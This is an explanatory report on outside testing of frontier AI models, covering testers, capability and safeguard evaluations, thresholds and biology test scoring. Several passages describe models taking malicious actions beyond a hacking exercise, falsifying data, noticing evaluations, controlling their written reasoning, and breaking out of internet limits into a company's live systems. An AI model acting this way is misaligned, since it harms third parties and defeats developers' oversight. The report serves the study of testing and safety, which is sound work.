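# Why outside testing of frontier AI models centres on biology and hacking, and how it is done

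## What external testing is and who does it

External testing of an AI model is testing by an organisation other than its developer. It matters most for the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. A lab usually publishes a system card with each major model, reporting what the model can do, which risks the lab looked for, how it tested for them and what protections it added. Outside testers' results often reach the public only as a summary in this card. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, and that companies sometimes use evaluators without naming them.

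Frontier AI models need outside testing partly because developers have a conflict of interest. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also loses time and market position if it decides the model is not, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The developer knows its model best and tests it first, but close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and a software company may lack people who know how a virologist or a professional hacker works. More openness from developers would only partly solve these problems, because they have good reason to keep some details private, such as exactly how they think someone might misuse a model to build a weapon.

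Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case where regulators let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They also point to Enron and Wirecard, whose outside auditors failed, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. So an outsider is not automatically a good check. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test frontier models, and would presumably gain if the practice grew.)

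A good test result does not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that the science was not yet mature enough for that. It valued outside tests for checking companies' claims, giving developers a second set of findings to act on, and keeping governments informed. It added that state testers can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack.

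The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, names three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. An assessor might re-run a test whose result fell just short of a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. Or the assessor might only review the method, asking for instance whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology. A review can also cover the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained the model itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders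 had the resources to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise the method instead, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They did so over several weeks, and OpenAI changed parts of the process and published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claim with different methods chosen by the assessor. It includes adversarial testing, where people try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Most people think of robustness testing when they hear "independent testing". It can catch flaws in the developer's whole approach that confirmation would miss.

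In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or extra labour, and may not judge any claim at all. OpenAI's expert panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 seem to fit here, at least partly. Biologists tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that outside assessment complements internal testing and does not replace it. Developers would be expected to take that view, but it is hard to dispute for now because, by the Forum's own account, few organisations can do outside assessments and no technical standards exist for them.

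### Who arranges the test

People use "external testing" for at least three different arrangements.

In the first kind of external testing, the developer commissions the test. It chooses the tester, gives it early access to the model and usually offers to pay. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors, though some turn it down. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things.

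In the second, a developer agrees to let a government institute test its models. The United States does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, dates the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies take part voluntarily, and much of the detail is not public. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September.

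In the third arrangement, someone tests a model after release, without needing the developer's help. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators work with the same access as an ordinary customer. Government institutes also test models this way, so the same tester can work under more than one arrangement. A 2026 comparison of hacking ability, posted in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, found that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

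Even the labs sometimes group these kinds of tester together. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked OpenAI whether it had commissioned outside tests before release, OpenAI said yes and listed the American and British government institutes alongside three private organisations (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Four months later, OpenAI described its work with the two governments separately from its third-party assessments. Separating them is more useful to a reader because the testers have different relationships with the company. A commissioned tester could lose the company as a client. A government institute doesn't work for the company, but still needs its continued cooperation. Someone who tests a released product has no obligation to the company, but if the model is closed, they can test only the version customers use, with its safeguards in place.

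In a fourth and weaker form of involvement, a tester licenses its questions to a lab. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, write that their organisation, SecureBio, now licenses evaluations to several frontier labs, and that system cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited its tests. Good questions from an independent author are useful, but if the lab runs them itself, it also decides how to set up the model and how hard to try to draw out its abilities. A reader who finds SecureBio's name in a system card should therefore check whether SecureBio tested the model or only wrote the test.

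### Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when its protections are absent or do not interfere, while a safeguard evaluation measures how well those protections stop harmful use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes both kinds for the same OpenAI model.

For the capability tests, OpenAI turned off its classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous biology questions before the model answers them. One of SecureBio's tests, World-Class Bio, consists of open-ended questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship and higher than any expert who had taken the test.

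SecureBio tested the model's safeguards later, once a limited group of customers had access. The prompts were a mix of harmless, dual-use (useful for both good and harm) and high-risk biology questions. A well-protected model should answer the harmless ones and refuse the high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

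The 68% is evidence about what a user could get if the protections failed, while the 66% is evidence about how often they held on one set of prompts. Weak refusals matter much less in a model that knows little biology, so in the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers assess capability first and evaluate the safeguards once a model has crossed a threshold.

Mistaking refusal for inability can make a capable model look harmless. SecureBio also had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which lacked the model's trained refusals. Most other organisations call this a helpful-only model. On one sensitive task, the railfree version set a new record, while the version meant for release refused to try. A tester with only the release version would have had no successes to report and could easily have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

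Safeguard evaluations also vary a lot in how hard the tester tries to get past the safeguards. SecureBio's prompts show whether a model can distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones, while expert attackers test whether a skilled and persistent person can get through. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that British government testers found a single method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The playbook treats comparisons between models as a separate kind of claim from those about capability or safeguards, because a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every model, while a capability test needs whatever conditions bring out a model's best performance.

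### The main testers

SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation whose AI team writes and runs tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skill. It also helps AI developers reduce the risk it measures. Mueller and Donoughe report that developers used its lists of dangerous topics to filter the training data of several frontier models.

Irregular, known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, is a security company that tests AI models' hacking ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones.

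The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body founded in November 2023. It tests AI models for chemical, biological and hacking risks, autonomy, and the strength of their safeguards. It also studies AI's effects on society. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, has changed its name twice. President Biden created it by executive order in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, MeriTalk reported. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and during 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its testing agreements with the labs still use the name CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The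 centre had no permanent director, and two former officials said that staff had begun reporting informally to the White House, which worried critics who want its findings free of politics. The same report said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST lists a recent item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

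METR and Apollo Research work mainly outside biology and hacking. METR measures how long a task a model can complete by itself, based on the time a person would need. Apollo looks for scheming, where a model hides its aims or deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI reported in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that METR tested its o1 model on autonomy and AI research tasks, and that Apollo tested it for scheming.

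Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking safeguards, runs public competitions in which people win prizes for getting models to break their rules.

### History: 2023 and 2024

Commissioned testing came first. OpenAI dates its support for outside evaluations of unreleased models to GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023.

That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release, especially for risks to national security and public safety. The agreement was not legally binding. Britain launched its institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own the same week.

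According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. On 2 April it signed a partnership with the American institute to test models jointly and share access to them. In May it published its first results, on hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, and the two institutes then jointly tested one model from each company. They published their findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

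## How far testing concentrates on biology and hacking, and why

Biology and hacking take up a large share of outside testing, though it is hard to say exactly how large. Recent system cards also report outside tests of deception, sabotage and other risks.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives the broadest count of evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards and matches every evaluation in them to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. It counts 519 evaluations, or about seven per card. The developers accounted for 68% of these, which leaves roughly 166 from everyone else, a little over two per card.

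The same outside organisations appear in different developers' model cards, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Evaluators and funders choose what to disclose, so there may be other links that are not public.

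The paper's abstract doesn't break its figures down by risk area, so they are good evidence that outside testing is limited but can't show whether biology and hacking dominate it. A count like this also gives a short quiz the same weight as several weeks of expert attacks. Individual system cards are a better guide to what outsiders test.

### What recent system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that the company called its most capable broad release when it launched in September. The table lists the outside tests OpenAI reported at launch and some areas where it named no outside tester.

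| Area | Outside tester | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan | Whether instructions hidden in outside content could hijack the model |
| Misalignment | UK AISI | Whether the model attacked targets outside its assigned task |
| Misalignment | Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage |
| Monitorability | UK AISI | How far the model could control or do without its written reasoning |
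| Biology: capability | SecureBio | Biological knowledge and multi-step tasks |
| Biology: safeguards | SecureBio | Refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of harmless ones |
| Hacking: capability | Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and longer attacks |
| Biology and hacking: safeguards | Four unnamed private organisations | Ways past the safeguards |
| AI self-improvement | None named | OpenAI ran the tests itself |
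| Health, under-18s, factual errors | None named | OpenAI ran the tests itself |

Four of the eight outside projects in the table deal directly with biology or hacking. That is a large share for two subjects, since the card covers about a dozen.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent follow them as if they came from its user. Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 such attacks while the model wrote code, used tools and operated a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker would succeed at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

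UK AISI tested Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended. It gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The setting was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning, so AISI couldn't say how much the result reveals about Astra's behaviour on real systems.

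Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement did little to reassure Apollo, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being evaluated. Between 41% and 51% of Astra's samples, depending on the reasoning setting, mentioned being in an evaluation.

AISI's other project studied the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Developers read this reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Astra obeyed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder maths problems without writing reasoning at all. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing, though AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitoring.

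Misalignment had two named outside testers in this card, as many as biology and hacking combined. But hacking comes up in the other rows too. AISI's misalignment test took place inside a hacking exercise, and Gray Swan looked for outcomes such as data theft and system compromise.

The pattern is different in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards: Fable is for general use and Mythos for vetted users. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The contents list has headings for outside testing under three subjects, namely the automation of AI research, the safeguards against hacking misuse, and prompt injection. It has no such heading under biology. (Headings are only a rough guide, since outsiders can contribute to a section without getting one.)

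METR did the outside testing on AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remains well below the company's human researchers. Anthropic had reported the same kind of check by METR for the earlier Mythos 5. OpenAI, by contrast, named an outside tester for biology but none for AI self-improvement. Judging by the headings, the two labs made nearly opposite choices in the same month about where to use outside testers.

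If a model card or safety framework from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI mentions SecureBio, that may mean only that the lab used questions licensed from SecureBio. Outsiders can test Chinese models without the developer's help if the weights are downloadable, as UK AISI did when it compared models' hacking ability.

All of this concerns tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Outsiders test more thoroughly than developers for harms such as bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another ICML paper, compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 248 third-party evaluations. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

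The focus on biology and hacking therefore appears mostly in the outside tests that system cards report, which often depend on early or special access to the model. Outsiders also study other aspects of AI.

### Severe harm and capability thresholds

The usual case for testing biology and hacking starts with how much harm a few people could do. In both fields, lack of skill is one thing that holds attackers back, and a capable model might supply that skill. OpenAI's biological threat models cover lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. Its worst hacking scenarios include a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

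OpenAI puts biological and chemical risks in a single category but gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The number of possible attackers also matters. Helping novices could greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while a trained virologist who gets help already had many of the necessary abilities.

This is a good reason to test models on biology and hacking, but it only weakly explains why outsiders should do the testing. OpenAI also lists AI self-improvement among the capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, but named no outside tester for it.

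Labs turn their worries about severe harm into capability thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic described the thresholds below in their 2026 system cards. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

| Developer and area | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | High: the model can give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats | Critical: the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention |
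| OpenAI: hacking | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Critical: without human intervention, the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal |
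| Anthropic: biology and chemistry | CB-1: the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: the model can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar biological thresholds. The lower one concerns a beginner and a known weapon, and the higher one concerns expert-level work on a new weapon. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and Critical in hacking, its first model to reach Critical there. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgement.

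Anthropic's card covers hacking in a long chapter separate from the tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Evidently, Anthropic can test a risk heavily without placing it under that policy.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, the acceleration of AI research, and harmful manipulation. For weapons and hacking, a model reaches the threshold if it helps enough to add harm on a severe scale.

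A threshold gives a developer a practical reason to want a second opinion, because the result can affect which safeguards it needs. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, Astra's hacking ability meant the company needed safeguards even for internal use.

But thresholds are a rather poor predictor of what outsiders test. OpenAI has a threshold for AI self-improvement but named no outside tester for it. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, which is not one of the three categories in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with it. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. It seems an outside tester with human participants could have helped.

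A safety framework can also set thresholds without committing the developer to much outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated these documents and gave one company 10% on the criterion of having third parties repeat its tests of safeguards. That company's framework mentioned external experts only as a supplement to its own security teams, and did not detail the experts' methods or what expertise they needed.

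### Expertise and checkable results

Labs depend heavily on outsiders for biological knowledge. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra reached the High threshold in biology, and outside scientists contributed to all of them. SecureBio supplied a set of virology questions. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, helped write questions about practical knowledge that scientists rarely put in papers. OpenAI adapted a third set from FutureHouse, a research organisation, and compared the model's answers with those of 19 PhD scientists. For the fourth, PhD scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves.

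The tests for the Critical threshold rely even more on outsiders. OpenAI obtained experimental data from companies and academic researchers, much of it unpublished so that the answers could not have been in the model's training data. It surveyed 14 outside experts about where to set the thresholds for three of the tests. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss which steps would limit someone trying to develop a new biological threat.

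Still, OpenAI ran these tests itself, with outside scientists supplying material and advice. A software company's lack of biological expertise explains very well why it needed that help, but only partly explains why a company would give an outside organisation the model and let it reach its own conclusions.

The expertise argument is weaker for hacking, because AI developers employ many people who understand software. OpenAI's own experts supervised Astra as it searched for flaws in a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI built two of its hacking benchmarks internally. A lab could do much of its hacking testing without outsiders. Outside specialists can still widen the range of targets, as Irregular did by testing on mobile phones and cloud databases as well as browsers.

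Secrecy limits who can do the testing. OpenAI does not publish its detailed biological threat scenarios because they might help an attacker, but it showed them to selected outside parties for feedback. A lab can share such material with only a few organisations it trusts, which probably helps explain why the same few testers keep appearing in different developers' cards.

Outsiders cannot assess some social impacts by testing a model through a chat window, because only the developer can report with authority where its training data came from, what its computing infrastructure costs, or how it treats the workers who moderate content. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports that developers said in interviews that these disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

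Hacking also attracts testers because success is often easy to check. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used for Astra, gives the model a target computer that holds a secret string called a flag. The model gets credit only if it breaks in and returns the flag. A program can verify this without an expert, but a second AI system also reviews each success to make sure that the model exploited the intended flaw and didn't take a shortcut. Hacking tests are also easy to repeat, so testers can compare many models on the same tasks.

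The direct equivalent in biology would be an attempt to make a weapon, which no responsible tester would allow, so biological tests rely on substitutes. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For the higher threshold, it asks them to predict the results of low-risk experiments that scientists have already done. A computer can mark these predictions too, but someone still has to decide what score would make a model dangerous. OpenAI said this was difficult and called its choices preliminary.

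The ease of checking results therefore explains the focus on hacking well, but not the focus on biology, where results are hard to interpret. If anything, that difficulty makes an independent view of biology results more valuable, because interpreting them depends so much on judgement.

### What governments ask for

Governments have their own reasons to care about weapons and attacks on computer systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's work since November 2023 as testing in areas critical to national security and public safety. Biology and hacking fall within those areas. Biased hiring advice from a chatbot is more naturally a matter for a consumer or equality regulator.

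The main federal testing scheme in the United States in 2026 covers only hacking. The voluntary framework, which the administration finalised in August, came out of an executive order of 2 June. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), it tests advanced models before their wider release to measure how well they can hack. AI agents had broken into real companies weeks before the announcement, so hacking was an obvious priority.

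A later American commitment is broader but less specific about what will be tested. In September, AI companies signed a White House accord that includes voluntary commitments on outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures without testing a model, so the accord may do little to change how testing is divided among risk areas.

European rules cover more risks. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It also asks them to use qualified, independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a developer has searched early for a suitable evaluator without finding one, or when the model is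 at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process.

The code already has some influence on labs. Anthropic hires outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company says it uses their findings in its risk assessments and in deciding whether to launch a model.

European demand has also led to funding for tests of manipulation, a less familiar risk. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, has funded two research groups, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to develop or run these tests for the EU's AI Office. Apart received $200,000 for six months of work, timed to finish before the Office's enforcement powers took effect in August. Without such tests, the Office would have no good way to tell whether a company had complied with its rule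 against manipulation risk. The grants also show how a single funder can affect which risks get tested, which matters because the field has so few funders.

OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 before either government institute existed, so government demand did not start the practice. Governments have probably reinforced the attention to biology and hacking since then, and Europe may now be widening it. Their influence is limited because the British and American institutes test unreleased models with the companies' permission. Transformer, a publication about AI, complained in its commentary *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this,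 even though the government had the expertise and the wish to check.

### Does the focus neglect other harms?

Critics can object that this testing focuses on rare disasters while users meet other problems every day. A chatbot may give bad medical advice, encourage an unhealthy attachment, or mishandle a conversation about suicide. OpenAI tested Astra for all of these problems but named no outside tester for any of them.

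The best reply is that these problems are easier to study without a lab's help. A researcher can check a released chatbot for bias from an ordinary account, and many do, as the 248 third-party evaluations in the social-impact study suggest. But testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon may require a version without refusals, protection for sensitive questions, and access before public release. When few organisations can do this work and they have only days or weeks, it makes sense to use them for tests nobody else can run.

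That reply justifies giving biology and hacking priority, but not leaving the other areas without an outside check before release. A model that handles vulnerable users badly can start doing harm on its first day, and independent studies take time. Developers can also publish their own test results without noticing mistakes in them. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on its health benchmark because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. An outside tester might have caught the error earlier.

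The objection about misalignment is more serious, and it concerns the kind of access testers get as much as the subjects they cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. They see little of the risks that come from a company's internal systems and practices, where AI agents may work with fewer restrictions. In the paper's main example, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened during internal testing, so a test that began shortly before release would have come too late.

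One reason to test hacking is that the tests also provide evidence about misalignment. A model that acted against its developer's wishes would be more dangerous if it could break out of the environment meant to contain it, and OpenAI's hacking threat model includes attacks that Astra might start without anyone asking. Hacking tests can also expose bad behaviour directly. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking evaluations.

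This overlap helps only with misbehaviour that shows up as hacking. Testing whether a model can break into a computer would not show whether it quietly does poor safety research or misleads its users. Apollo's work on deception and AISI's work on sabotage address these problems more directly, but Apollo had three days with Astra and doubted that its reassuring results meant much.

*Embedded Assessments* proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, including internal systems, documents and staff, usually at the company's offices. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026. It examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Embedded evaluators have also investigated the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in. So far these projects have been short, with few evaluators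 and a narrow range of internal activity to examine.

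## How outsiders test biological capability

Outsiders test biological capability in four main ways. They put written questions to the model, set it long tasks on a computer, have biologists question it, or run trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. These methods are listed roughly from the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive and most realistic. A tester can run several question sets in a few days, while the largest trial described below took eight weeks and 153 participants.

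### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio used every method except a human trial when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October. SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days in all, but only the last week with the versions closest to what customers would get. In April, it had only a week to test GPT-5.5.

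OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model with different protections:

- One version had the biology classifiers turned off but kept its trained refusals. After SecureBio's first findings, OpenAI sent an updated version of this one.
- The railfree version had neither classifiers nor trained refusals, so its results show what the model could do if every protection failed.
- Three more versions had the full safeguards that customers would meet.

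With all of these, SecureBio could tell which layer of protection stopped a request. A tester with only the finished product can see that a request was refused, but may not know whether the model or a classifier was responsible. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, and SecureBio decided for itself how to test it.

### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the three public question sets that labs use most for biological risk, according to Ho and Berg's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming to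 test practical know-how that people can't look up online.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The experts answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet, but not use AI or consult colleagues. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The experts scored low partly because the marking is strict. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get a whole seven-statement question right only about 21% of the time. A score of 61% would need about 93% accuracy on each statement. The model is therefore better than the experts at these questions, but a score almost three times as high doesn't mean three times the knowledge of virology.

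VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives VCT results for another AI model, therefore describes the test as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

SecureBio ran four other question sets on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model also scored about 61% on an updated VCT that is harder to beat with shortcuts, which is some evidence that shortcuts don't explain its original result. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on it than GPT-6 Astra, but worse on a molecular biology set and on World-Class Bio, the test of specialist knowledge.

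Scores on the two tests with the longest run of results have moved in opposite directions. On VCT, the scores of OpenAI's flagship models rose from about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 57.8% for GPT-6 Astra and then to about 61%. On World-Class Bio, they fell from 67.6% to 61.6% and then fell again. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could easily have reported a steady rise or a steady decline. SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

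Question sets also differ in how well they reflect real work. Ho and Berg think VCT is substantially more informative about biological risk than the other two common sets. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) reminded them of a science quiz, perhaps because its designers built it mainly to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models. ProtocolQA, part of a larger set by FutureHouse, tests whether a model can find errors added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

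ProtocolQA is one of the few test sets on which a leading model still trails good human scientists. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the set's multiple-choice questions so that the model has to answer in its own words. GPT-6 Astra got 41% of them right, or 45% after adjusting for refusals. The 80th-percentile score among the PhD scientists who took the same test was 54%. Whether a model outperforms experts can therefore depend heavily on the choice of test and the form of the answers.

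### Correcting for refusals

Refused questions score zero, so testers correct raw scores for refusals, using different methods with confusingly similar names. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score is the share of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse. OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer. This is deliberately an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong.

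Results on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, depend heavily on the scoring method. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 48.44% and an adjusted score of 63.46%. If refusals earned nothing in the raw score, the difference means the model refused about 15% of the questions.

| What happens to refused questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
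| They count as wrong (raw score) | 48.44 out of 100 | 48.4% |
| The tester leaves them out (SecureBio's method) | 48.44 out of 84.98 | 57.0% |
| They count as right (OpenAI's method) | 48.44 + 15.02 out of 100 | 63.5% |

A reader who assumed that OpenAI's adjusted score was the same kind as SecureBio's would conclude that the model had refused about 24% of the questions, since 48.44 is 76% of 63.46. That is more than 1.5 times the actual refusal rate.

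The choice of method does not change OpenAI's conclusion on this test, because all three scores are well above its expert threshold of 36.4%. It does matter on a 60-question test of practical knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. Its raw score of 63% is below the expert baseline of 80%, but the adjusted score of 90% and the 86% that SecureBio's method would give are both above it.

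Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so its adjusted scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributed most of that rise to safety training rather than greater biological capability.

Leaving out refused questions can bias the score, because the questions that remain may not be typical. If a model mostly refuses the hardest ones, its score on the rest will be too high. SecureBio noted in its GPT-5.5 assessment that models refusing between 35% and 90% of questions can score higher on those they do answer. Excluding refusals is therefore fairly safe when a model refuses a few questions but unreliable when it refuses most of them. A railfree model largely avoids the problem, but outsiders can use one only if the developer provides it.

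### Tasks on a computer

Question sets measure whether a model can give a good answer, but not whether it can complete a long task, so testers also run the model as an agent. They give it a goal, software tools and time, and let it plan and correct its own work.

One of SecureBio's agent tests, ReproBAIT, gives the model scientific papers that describe specialised AI tools for biology and asks it to rebuild each tool without outside help. SecureBio then compares the rebuilt tool's performance with that reported in the paper. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, so at least one of its tools worked better than the original. The task is harmless and would be useful to many honest researchers, but the results show that the model can do skilled computational biology without step-by-step guidance.

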